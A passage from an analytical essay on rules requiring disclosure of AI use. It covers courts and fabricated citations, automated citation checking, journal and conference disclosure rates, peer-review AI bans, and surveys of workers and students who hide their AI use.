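There appears to be no published comparison of courts with and without AI rules, but researchers could make one. Many US federal courts assign cases to judges at random, and one judge may have an AI order while another in the same courthouse has none. Researchers could sample briefs from both judges' cases and check every citation. If 2 per cent of briefs filed without an order contained a fabricated citation, they would need about 2,300 briefs from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 1 per cent under an order. The comparison might understate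 the orders' effect, because a lawyer who learns to check citations for one judge probably checks them for the other as well.

### How concealment comes to light

Courts usually discover hidden AI use because a citation turns out to be wrong and a judge asks about it. Some lawyers then admit it, and others make matters worse.

In a case involving the firm K&L Gates, lawyers filed a brief based on research that another lawyer had sent them. When the special master, appointed by the court to help with the case, raised concerns about part of the brief, they removed that part and sent a revised version that still contained about six AI errors, without mentioning AI. In his ruling, quoted by Ehrlich (2025), the special master called their conduct "deeply troubling". In Colorado, a federal judge found misquotations and non-existent cases in a brief for Mike Lindell, the head of MyPillow. According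 to Law360, one of his lawyers admitted using AI only after the judge asked directly.

In *Ko v. Li*, Justice Fred Myers of the Ontario Superior Court asked the lawyer Jisuh Lee in May 2025 whether AI had prepared her factum. According to his decision that month, as quoted by the AI Incident Database, she said that her office did not usually use AI, but *From hallucination to indictment* (Escott, 2025) reports that she flatly denied using it. She later said that a student had prepared the factum. Myers accepted her apology and ended the contempt proceedings.

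On September 30, she wrote to the court without being asked and admitted that there was no student and that she had used ChatGPT herself. She said she had lied out of "fear of the potential consequences and sheer embarrassment". In December, Myers referred her to the province's Attorney General for possible prosecution for criminal contempt. Her story about the student might have gone unchallenged if she had not confessed.

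Ontario had no rule that required Lee to disclose AI use. She lied because she had been caught filing fake cases, and lawyers in that position have reasons to lie with or without a disclosure rule. But a rule can add another reason. When the *Hussein* lawyer finally admitted using AI, he was also admitting that he had violated the court's notice. Someone who discovers a fake citation after filing may be more reluctant to report it if doing so reveals a second offence.

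A few courts have tried to make correction easier. British Columbia's Property Assessment Appeal Board tells parties to correct the record as soon as they find an error. The Orlando order created a limited safe harbour by giving filers ten days to withdraw earlier documents that might have broken the rules. Macintosh Zheng recommends that other courts add a way to correct mistakes, because almost every policy he read covers only what happens to people who get caught.

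None of these cases involved a signed statement that later proved false. Cases of missing certificates are easier to find, and judges have ruled on them in different ways. Mealey's *Pro Se Plaintiffs’ Failure To Comply With AI Certifications Nets Different Results* (2025) describes two people representing themselves, one in Georgia and one in North Carolina, who did not include the certificates. One court struck out the filing. The other held that a disclosure rule exists to protect the court, not to give parties a way to remove an opponent's filings.

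Judges can also suspect AI where there was none. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, a Missouri case on Charlotin's list, the insurer blamed the mistakes on typing and eyesight errors. The court called this explanation "simply not credible" but later accepted a technical audit that traced the mistakes to a person.

### The arguments over disclosure orders

The Federal Court justifies its declaration mainly as notice to the opposing party. Diner said he hoped that opposing lawyers would do most of the checking, as an adversarial system expects. This works only if filers declare and opponents have the time and skill to check. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer filed fake citations against an opponent who had no lawyer. The judge noted that no adversary was capable of pointing them out, so the court had to investigate itself.

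Supporters also see the orders as a way to educate people. The Orlando certificate makes even people who used no AI sign that they must read every case they cite. For people representing themselves, who file most of the documented fake citations, the form may be the first warning that a chatbot can invent a case. A form reaches them more reliably than a notice on a court's website, which may explain some of the silence in Canada. Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers may not learn this until every court demands a declaration, though she expects some to sign it and still cite fake cases.

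Another argument is that a specific rule gives judges clear grounds for punishment. Moore relied on such a rule in *Hussein*, distinguishing the lawyer's breach from the conduct in *Ko v. Li* because Ontario did not require disclosure.

The main objection to AI disclosure orders is that judges could already sanction lawyers for unsupported legal claims. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims have support in existing law, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* argues that this makes many AI orders redundant. The National Law Review's June article adds that a lawyer reckless enough to break Rule 11 won't be deterred by another form.

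That may be true of reckless lawyers, but some offenders appear to be naive. The *Hussein* lawyer said he had relied on his AI tool in good faith, and many people caught in the United States have no legal training. They might believe that asking a chatbot was a reasonable inquiry. A sentence telling them to open every case would correct that, and would help more than a sentence about AI use. This favours the certificate requirement in these orders over the disclosure requirement.

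The *Judicature* article also warns that the orders will discourage useful technology, especially for people who can't afford a lawyer. This is plausible, given that freelancers in the experiment cut their AI use when an evaluator could see it. In Canada's Federal Court, such an effect would be invisible, because lawyers who gave up AI to avoid declaring it and lawyers who hid their use both file documents without a declaration. Crampton's first explanation may therefore be partly right.

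Another objection is that disclosure could reveal work product, the preparations for a case that US doctrine protects from the other side. Stating that AI helped with a brief reveals little, but Fuentes's order also required lawyers to name the tool and say how they used it. Those details could show which arguments a lawyer had tested or which questions she found hard.

In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a plaintiff raised a work-product objection to Judge Wang's Colorado order and claimed that it compelled speech and violated his rights to due process and equal protection. In April 2026, she rejected all of these arguments as "without merit". The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) supports the ruling on speech, because courts already compel statements such as word counts and the names of those who funded a brief. The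 ruling settles less about work product, because it is a trial judge's decision on her own order, and the order requires filers to state only whether they used AI and whether someone checked the result.

The most common objection to disclosure rules is the burden they impose. One certificate takes a minute, but a lawyer who practises in many courts must find out what wording each judge wants. The Orlando order requires filers to disclose whenever they are unsure whether something counts as AI. This protects honest filers from accidental perjury, but it will also flag work in which AI played almost no part, which makes the flags less useful to anyone checking the filings.

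### Checking citations at filing

Some lawyers would make fake citations harder to file instead of asking whether filers used AI. A June article in the National Law Review proposes that filers submit a copy of every case they cite. The court's electronic filing system would compare the copies with the citations and reject any filing with a missing copy. The article argues that an invented case has no text to submit.

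In the Avianca case, Judge Castel attached to his ruling the full text of one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both copied that text into their own databases, with links to the other fake cases it cited, and removed it within days. A chatbot can write a fake opinion as easily as a fake citation, so a filing system that collected copies of cited opinions would have to compare each one with an official source.

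National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) proposes a rule requiring every citation to link to the case in an official source or a reputable database, so a lawyer trying to link to an invented case would discover the problem before filing. New York's commercial courts have encouraged such links since 2020. But the model rule exempts people representing themselves unless the court orders otherwise, and they account for most of the US cases involving fabricated citations.

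A link shows only that a case exists. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counts, a party cited a real authority for a claim it does not support. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could also find errors of this kind. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 AI-written descriptions of rulings. In the main test, the AI systems could search legal databases and the web.

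GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, found the most errors. The table shows the share of each type of error it caught, as reported in the paper and in the team's blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson), which gives a separate set of results.

| Error | Blog post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | over 80% |
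| The name and the citation belong to different cases | 97.1% | over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% | 52.8% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | 82.6% | 95.2% |
| The case does not say what the brief claims | 84.0% | 83.2% |

Page numbers were hardest because free databases often lack the official page breaks. The software also found more than ten citation mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. An AI-disclosure rule would not have led anyone to those mistakes.

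False alarms are the main obstacle. Only 41 per cent of the passages GPT-5 flagged in the paper's test contained a planted error. For Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, running Opus 4.8, the figure was 76 per cent, but it caught only 63 per cent of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained errors. Real filings probably have a much lower error rate, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

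Gaps in access to case law explain some of these false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that are missing from CourtListener, a free US database. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as suspect, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. A court that automatically rejected flagged filings would turn away honest people who cite obscure cases, but it could reasonably use the software to choose which citations a clerk should look up. Checking whether a case exists is easier in Canada because CanLII is free and covers recent decisions almost completely, though Liu and colleagues note that it does not let AI agents search it.

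Checking whether a real case supports a claim remains harder. Demir gave newer models passages from court opinions, each citing a case, and asked them to choose which of several descriptions matched what the cited case had decided. Every question also offered "none", which was the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions because he had replaced the correct description with one from another case. The six general-purpose models chose a wrong description in 38 to 86 per cent of those 1,670 questions. He used low-cost models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better.

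The most cautious system Demir tested was Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It chose a wrong description in 30 per cent of the questions with no correct one, but it also answered "none" in 26 per cent of the questions that had one, so clerks would often have to check citations that were correct. When Demir accepted the best general-purpose model's answer only if a model of Jev's type agreed, the number of wrong citations halved. Such models cost less than six cents per 1,000 questions, so a court could afford to run one on every brief, including those whose filers say they used no AI.

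## Research papers and peer reviews

Judges usually learn of hidden AI use from false citations. Journals and conferences can also examine the prose, since chatbots favour certain words, so they can measure AI use without relying on what authors admit.

### Estimating AI use from prose

Suppose that 1 per cent of abstracts (the summaries that open research papers) contained the word "pivotal" before chatbots existed, and that 11 per cent of chatbot-written abstracts contain it. If 2.6 per cent of this year's abstracts do, and α is the share that came from chatbots, then

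2.6 = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 11

and α is 16 per cent. In practice, researchers fit many words at once and choose the α that best explains all their frequencies. The result describes a group of papers and cannot identify any single author.

α is also not exactly the share of authors who used AI, because the word counts come out much the same whether a sixth of authors let a chatbot write the whole abstract or every author lets it write a sixth. The estimate is too high if people start using words typical of chatbots in their own writing, and too low if AI users delete those words. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) argues that many users do delete the best-known ones, and its evidence is that less publicised words have not declined in the same way. It takes this as a sign that some authors hide their AI use, though authors may also delete a word because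 it has become a cliché.

Commercial detectors classify one text at a time. The easiest way to measure their false alarms is to run them on writing that predates ChatGPT. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, did this with submissions to the ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). The detector wrongly flagged 40 of 18,467 pre-ChatGPT abstracts, or 0.22 per cent. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 44 of 20,000 conference submissions.

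The old abstracts can't show how much AI text the detector misses. The detector also could not distinguish text that AI had written from text that AI had translated or edited, and many disclosure rules treat these differently.

### Forty to one

He and Bu (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) applied the word-frequency method to 5.2 million abstracts from 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy the researchers could find. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

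*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* reports that AI text increased steeply from 2023 onwards, in parallel in journals with and without AI policies. This is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure rules, because nearly all the journals with policies allow AI and only ask authors to declare it. AI use could stay the same even if every author complied.

The statistical test could also have missed a moderate effect. AI content grew by an average of 0.042 log points a month in journals with policies and 0.059 in those without, which would compound to 66 and 103 per cent a year. The monthly figures vary so much that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.722).

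He and Bu then searched 164,579 full papers for disclosures. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, only 76 disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The share rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, when their estimate of AI content was about 40 times the disclosure rate. The sample contains only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the 0.43 per cent figure is based on at most 19 disclosures.

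The 40-to-1 ratio is weaker evidence of rule-breaking than it looks. Some journals do not require authors to disclose light editing, and the word-frequency method cannot distinguish light editing from AI-written text. The researchers counted disclosure statements in the methods and acknowledgements, but many journals ask for them in a section just before the references, and a few collect them on a form or in a cover letter that readers never see. However, if many authors used AI for only part of an abstract, the share who used it is higher than α and the gap is wider than 40 to 1.

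Other searches of published papers also find few disclosures. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* found disclosures in 1,551 of about 2.6 million articles from 2024, or 0.06 per cent. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a review of more than 2,000 medical education articles that found disclosures in 2.5 per cent.

### Whether the policies increased disclosure

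Two-thirds of the 76 disclosing papers appeared in journals with AI policies, but this is not enough to tell whether the policies increase disclosure, because He and Bu do not report what share of all the sampled papers those journals published. If the share was 70 per cent, the same as the share of journals with policies, authors in those journals disclosed slightly less often than others. If it was 50 per cent, they disclosed twice as often.

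Even if the share were known, 76 papers would be too few to tell whether authors in policy journals disclose more or less often than others. If the share were 70 per cent, the data would fit anything from about half as often to 1.4 times as often. The full-text sample also leans heavily towards open-access journals, because their papers are easier to download.

He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so they count a 2023 paper as published under a policy even if the journal only adopted one in 2024. They acknowledge that their results do not necessarily mean the policies are ineffective, and suggest that policies may be leading some researchers to disclose AI use. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that their analysis does not establish that policies had this effect, since disclosure could have risen for other reasons.

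Nearly 800 journals added a disclosure rule between January and October 2025. A better test would compare disclosure rates in those journals before and after the change with rates in journals that still had no rule. Researchers would need about 5,400 full papers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the disclosure rate from 0.43 per cent.

### Journals that ask at submission

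Authors disclose more often when the journal asks them directly. BMJ Group, a medical publisher, has required authors to disclose AI use with every submission since April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* that authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of 25,114 manuscripts, or 5.7 per cent. Most of these authors had used AI to improve their writing. They named chatbots in 57 per cent of the disclosures, or about 3 per cent of all manuscripts.

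Submissions that disclosed AI use had slightly fewer authors on average (8.39 against 8.90), contrary to Fourie's prediction that larger teams would find disclosure easier because they share the stigma.

The JAMA Network, which publishes the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and related titles, began asking authors about AI use in 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that authors declared it in 2.7 per cent of 82,829 manuscripts, and that the rate rose from 1.6 per cent in September 2023 to 4.2 per cent in May 2025. Their later letter, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, puts the rate at up to 6 per cent.

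These rates are still far below any plausible level of use. AlFayyad's team cites surveys in which 50 to 76 per cent of researchers use AI in their work, though that does not mean they use it on every paper. The AACR data allow a closer comparison because they include both a detector's results and the authors' declarations. Evanko and Di Natale found probable AI text in 23 per cent of the abstracts submitted in 2024, up from almost none before ChatGPT. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that fewer than 25 per cent of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required it.

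That proportion seems to come from the first half of 2025, when the detector flagged 36 per cent of 7,177 abstracts and 9 per cent of all submissions came with a declaration. Nine is a quarter of 36, but the disclosure rate among flagged authors is likely to be lower, because some declarations probably came from authors whose abstracts the detector did not flag. The low rate would be less concerning if many flagged authors had used AI only for editing that they did not think they had to declare.

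### Sixty-four per cent at one conference

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences that review full papers, and some of these conferences get far more disclosures. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) examined two of them, ICLR (machine learning) and EMNLP (language processing), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*.

| Where | Papers | Place of disclosure | Share disclosing |
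|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu's journals, 2023–25 | 75,172 published | in the paper | 0.1% |
| JAMA Network, 2023–25 | 82,829 submitted | question at submission | 2.7% |
| BMJ Group, 2024 | 25,114 submitted | statement at submission | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 3,216 accepted | paper or checklist | 40% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 submitted | separate section of the paper | 64% |

ICLR made undisclosed AI use a breach of its code of ethics, and its authors work in a field where AI carries less stigma than in medicine. The table can't separate the effects of these factors from the effect of the form itself, but it does show that researchers will disclose under at least some rules. At ICLR, disclosure was more common than heavy AI use. A detector scan reported in Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) found that only 9 per cent of the papers were more than half AI text,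 and that people had written most or all of 61 per cent.

Reviewers could learn little from most of the statements, however. About 96 per cent of those at ICLR mentioned editing the paper, while 2 per cent mentioned generating synthetic data, a use that could affect the results. One three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 submissions with no authors in common, and a detector classified it as AI-generated. Mohapatra and Pruthi call such disclosures performative, meaning that authors include them to satisfy the rule.

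Disclosure statements are also of limited help to reviewers deciding which papers to check. When 64 per cent of papers carry one, checking only those papers finds at most 1.6 times as many AI errors as checking the same number at random, even if every AI user has disclosed.

For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* makes the disclosure section mandatory and lists common research tasks and how necessary it is to disclose LLM use in each. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* recommends requiring a declaration even from authors who used no AI tools, as Judge Wang does in Colorado and as many journals do for conflicts of interest.

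### Why authors stay silent

Many authors don't think they have anything to declare. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always needed). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, but respondents thought disclosure was rarely necessary for some tasks, including editing a paper for readability. Ratings fell by 0.44 points when a person closely supervised the AI. An author who polishes her English with a chatbot and doesn't disclose it is therefore following her colleagues' norms, though she may be breaking her journal's rule. In a survey of 777 researchers cited by Mohapatra and Pruthi, people similarly decided for themselves that their use was appropriate, or regarded it as normal.

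RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, reports that some authors of medical papers also avoid disclosure because they expect biased editorial reviews. Their concern has some basis. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites a 2026 study in which human reviewers gave weak papers lower ratings when they contained detectable AI text, but did not rate strong papers lower. Evanko and Di Natale found that editors were substantially more likely to reject a manuscript before review if it contained AI text. AI text may have been more common in poor manuscripts, but a truthful disclosure would then still lower an editor's expectations.

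The penalty affects some authors more than others. In the AACR data, authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that authors who disclose AI translation may reveal that they are not native speakers, and they suggest hiding such disclosures from reviewers.

Ahmetoglu and colleagues add two reasons people may not disclose AI use, forgetting and guilt, neither of which is strategic. In an experiment they describe, people wrote and generated ideas with and without AI, and a week later often misremembered which ideas and sentences were their own, especially when they had combined their own work with the AI's. Authors who fill in a disclosure at submission may have to recall months of work. Some people also feel guilty when they use AI for a task they think a person should do.

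The same researchers built a form that collects details of AI use task by task and then drafts a disclosure statement. When 31 authors tried it, their statements averaged 127 characters longer and were more complete than those they had written unaided, and the authors were no less comfortable with them. This suggests that some omissions happen because authors have to write the statement without help, not because they want to hide their AI use. But the volunteers had already agreed to disclose, so the trial can't show whether the form would persuade people who would rather not disclose.

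Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, is less forgiving than He and Bu, who described authors as taking a "cautious approach" to disclosure. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Glynn compares failing to disclose AI use to hiding a conflict of interest and says, "I would describe it as a lie". Glynn also blames publishers for exempting "light editing". The term has no clear boundary, so honest authors have a reason not to disclose and dishonest authors can use the exemption as an excuse.

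### Punishing undisclosed use

In November 2025, ICLR announced that it would reject, without review, papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. It used detectors only to choose papers for a closer look and acted only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Its retrospective, ICLR (2026), lists 779 rejections without review for all causes combined, with no separate figure for undisclosed AI use.

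The invented references were easier to detect. Software compared each reference with bibliographic databases and the web, and at least three people then examined every paper it flagged, because the software made many mistakes, for example with translated titles. This process verified the references, so, as in Canada's Federal Court, authors who hid their AI use but checked their references ran little risk.

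The position paper track at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, took a stricter line in 2026. It allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and authors had to state how they had used it. NeurIPS (2026) describes what the organisers did after a detector scored each of the 969 submissions by the share of its passages that looked AI-written:

| Score | Further evidence | Outcome | Papers |
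|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | none needed | rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | several solo papers by one author, or an author with another rejection | rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | authors denied AI use or did not declare any | rejected | 22 |
| 80–90% | none | asked to prove compliance | 123 |

The 22 papers in the third row are the clearest case of punishment for a missing or false disclosure. An author whose paper scored 60 per cent kept her place if she had declared AI use and lost it if she had not. Unlike most rules, this gives honest users something in return for the disclosure penalty. It also depends on the detector not flagging papers wrongly. The organisers tested it on ten text samples and it flagged none of the permitted uses, but ten samples are too few to reliably reveal an error that occurs once in a hundred papers.

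The 123 borderline authors had to supply a version history showing their paper's text before and after AI edits. The organisers expect such records to become a default. The records are a kind of usage log, and authors who keep them can use them to prove that their declarations are accurate.

### Bans on AI in peer review

Peer reviewers, the researchers who judge submissions, face stricter rules than authors, partly because manuscripts are confidential. AACR banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale report that detections of AI text in review comments then dropped "by >50%", but their counts, 46 before and 34 after, show a fall of 26 per cent, which could be due to chance. Detections then resumed their rise, and in 2024 the detector flagged 348 reviews, an average of 87 a quarter.

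JAMA Network reviewers may not enter any part of a manuscript into a chatbot, and must say on the review form whether they used AI. Between July 2023 and March 2025, 0.7 per cent said they had, according to Science Editor's *Annual Meeting Reports*. For many reviewers, truthfully answering "yes" would mean admitting they had broken the chatbot rule.

The best evidence on what a ban does comes from a trial at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with over 24,000 submissions. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked with the organisers to randomly assign willing reviewers to one of two policies. One policy banned AI, and the other allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work.

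The ban reduced AI use without ending it. A detector classified 48 per cent of reviews submitted under the ban as human-written, compared with 35 per cent under the permissive policy. In an anonymous survey of ICML reviewers, 22.5 per cent of those under the ban said they had used AI anyway, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Those who broke the rules cited heavy workloads and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Among reviewers who had not used AI, 62 per cent gave the policy as a reason.

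The detector's figure for rule-breaking is more than twice the survey's. It may be too high because the ban exempted ordinary grammar checkers, which may leave traces that a detector could mistake for AI. The survey's figure may be too low, since only about 7 per cent of reviewers took part and those the conference had already caught were excluded. The true share is probably between a quarter and a half.

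*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML detected banned AI use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. The detection test was designed to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making even one false accusation. The conference rejected 497 papers because 398 of the reviewers, who had to review in return for submitting them, broke the ban.

If the survey's figure of 22.5 per cent holds for all the reviewers who were not caught, the conference caught about one in six of those who broke the ban. If the detector's estimate is closer to the truth, it caught fewer than one in ten. Many reviewers risked losing a paper, a heavy penalty in a field where careers depend on papers, though some may not have understood which policy applied to them. Two months later, nearly 10 per cent of the reviewers surveyed were unsure which policy they had been under.

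The policy made almost no difference to scores or acceptance rates. The conference accepted 27.0 per cent of papers randomly switched to the ban and 26.5 per cent of those left under the permissive policy. But the ban changed whether a review looked human-written in only about one case in eight, so the trial would have shown only about an eighth of any effect that AI has on an individual review.

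ICML did not test a disclosure rule, so nobody knows whether the reviewers who broke the ban would have declared their AI use if the conference had allowed it and asked. ICLR will try this in 2027 under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, which permits limited AI help but requires reviewers to disclose it and to submit their original text and their exchanges with the AI.

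### Retraction or responsibility

In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, told journals to require declarations of AI use. In 2025 it made undisclosed use a ground for retracting a published paper. A retraction can damage a career, so being caught after publication can now harm an author far more than having a manuscript rejected. The change does little to make authors more likely to be caught, because a detector's score is weak evidence against a single paper, especially where the author may have used AI only to polish the text.

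The change could also discourage authors from correcting the record after publication, unless journals offer them a safe harbour like the Orlando judge's.

Other researchers would rather stop asking about tools. *When disclosure rules are not enough* argues for looking at whether authors have grounds for their claims and have evaluated what the model produced. Many reviewers in the ICML survey similarly wanted conferences to hold people accountable for what they sign. Everyone would sign the same statement of responsibility, as with Ontario's certificate for lawyers.

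In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, 71 per cent of researchers wanted AI disclosures to include a declaration of responsibility, but only 23 per cent of disclosures at ICLR and 2 per cent at EMNLP had one. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template in which authors list the tasks AI performed, explain how they checked each one, and accept responsibility for the result.

The NeurIPS organisers object that readers can't tell whether authors have verified AI-written text, so reviewers have to take the authors' word for it. The anonymous ICML survey gives this worry some support, since 17 per cent of the reviewers who had used AI did not say that they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. The statement that appeared in 95 unrelated ICLR papers also ended with a claim of "full responsibility for the content of the manuscript".

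## Surveys of workers and students

Detection software can scan millions of published abstracts, but outsiders rarely see the memos and essays that people write at work or university. Researchers mostly rely on asking people whether they use AI and whether they admit it, and some may not answer truthfully.

### How many workers hide AI use

In the largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 employees, according to Melbourne Business School. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, so the answers are almost two years old. The university's researchers ran the study independently, with funding from the university and KPMG, whose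 member firms advise companies on AI.

Over half of the employees admitted keeping quiet about using AI in their work and passing off its output as their own. The questionnaire asked how often people had done such things, with answers from "never" to "very often". The students' version of the item read "Avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work", and 25 per cent of students answered never, 19 per cent rarely and 56 per cent sometimes or more often. The share of students who reported hiding AI use is therefore 75 per cent if "rarely" counts and 56 per cent if it doesn't. The team's headline figures for misconduct generally count "rarely" as a yes, so they can include someone who kept quiet about using AI only once, for a single email.

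Most later surveys are smaller, cover only the United States and come from companies with products to sell. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports a survey for Slingshot, which makes work-management software, and BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears* gives the survey's sample size. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* reports a survey by Resume Now, which helps people write job applications. Caldwell's *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI* (2026) cites one by ResumeBuilder, a similar business. Fortune (2026) covers the yearly survey by WalkMe, which sells AI software to large companies. The table also includes a survey that Atlassian ran alongside its experiment on the downsides of disclosure.

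| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 | over 32,000 employees, 47 countries | avoiding revealing AI use, presenting its output as their own | over half |
| Slingshot | 500 people | keeping their AI use at work quiet | 45% |
| Resume Now, December 2025 | 1,012 employed adults | using AI privately without telling their manager | 15% |
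| ResumeBuilder, April 2026 | those worried about layoffs, in a sample of 1,000 full-time employees | never telling their manager that AI was doing the work | 62.8% |
| WalkMe, 2026 | 2,037 working adults | passing off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |
| Atlassian, April–May 2026 | 1,006 knowledge workers | being open about AI use with their manager and peers | about 75% |

WalkMe's survey is the most useful of these for following a trend, because the company asked about the same behaviour a year earlier. In 2025, 48.7 per cent of respondents admitted passing off AI work as their own, and the share fell by a third in the next survey. Workers may have become more honest, or they may be behaving as before but no longer think of an AI-drafted report as somebody else's work.

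### Why the figures differ so much

A worker who drafts a routine email with AI and doesn't mention it would probably deny hiding anything. In Slingshot's survey, 47 per cent of workers aged 18 to 28 said they concealed AI use because they worried about being judged. Older workers mostly said they saw no need to mention it, including 57 per cent of those aged 45 to 60. Most of these surveys therefore include people who didn't mention their AI use but weren't concealing it, since concealment requires a rule or a direct question.

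Figures on rule-breaking don't measure how many people hide their AI use, because someone can paste company data into a banned chatbot and tell the whole team, or use the approved assistant and tell nobody. In the Melbourne study, almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and most AI users relied on free public tools instead of ones their employer provided.

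The surveys' percentages are also shares of different groups. Resume Now's 15 per cent is a share of all respondents, 59 per cent of whom had not used AI at work. Among the 40 per cent who had, about 38 per cent (15 in 40) had kept it from their manager.

Surveys that ask whether people have *ever* hidden AI use produce high figures even among people who disclose most of it. Suppose a worker uses AI for 50 tasks a year and has a 5 per cent chance of hiding each use. The chance that she hides at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. In an office of such workers, managers would be told of 95 per cent of the AI use, yet about nine in ten staff could truthfully say they had hidden it.

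Atlassian's finding that about three in four are open about using AI is therefore compatible with the Melbourne figure. The samples also differ, since 94 per cent of Atlassian's had used AI at work. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 US employees in which half used it at least a few times a year. People have less to hide in offices where nearly everyone uses AI. If Atlassian's figure is right, most knowledge workers disclose their use despite the penalty Atlassian measured in its own experiment. But a disclosure rule requires more than general openness, because a manager may know that an analyst uses AI and still not know which of her memos to check.

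Some of the openness may also be exaggerated, because it is embarrassing to admit to not using AI when the boss wants everyone to use it. Omni Calculator (2026) surveyed 918 employed adults, and 26 per cent admitted that they had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team.

### Sixty per cent and ninety per cent

Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, tried to measure how much people underreport their use of AI. They anonymously surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own AI use and then about their peers'. About 60 per cent reported using AI themselves, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90 per cent. Imas gave a second comparison in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025). When students were asked how many days a week other students used AI, the median answer was four to five, but the most common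 answer about their own use was zero to one.

The researchers think students under-reported their own AI use because of social desirability bias, the habit of giving answers that make one look good. A student who feels bad about admitting that she uses AI may find it easier to say that her friends do. Imas says he has no record of what students actually did, but he estimates that close to 90 per cent used AI. If he is right, a third of the users denied it in a survey that could not get them into trouble. Students would presumably under-report even more in a signed declaration to the person who marks their essay.

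To test the explanation, the team described the gap to 98 other undergraduates and asked what caused it. The students largely pointed to shame, and one mentioned the fear of expulsion. But both groups were guessing about other people, the original 338 about habits and these 98 about motives.

The gap could also mean that students overestimate how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report notes that the researchers raised this possibility, since students constantly hear about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops in class. For similar reasons, students often overestimate how much their peers drink.

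Part of the gap may come from the wording. According to The Hechinger Report, 90 per cent believed that the average student on campus uses AI. If 60 per cent of students use it, the average student does, and every perfectly informed and honest student would answer yes. The wording can't easily explain the difference in days per week, though.

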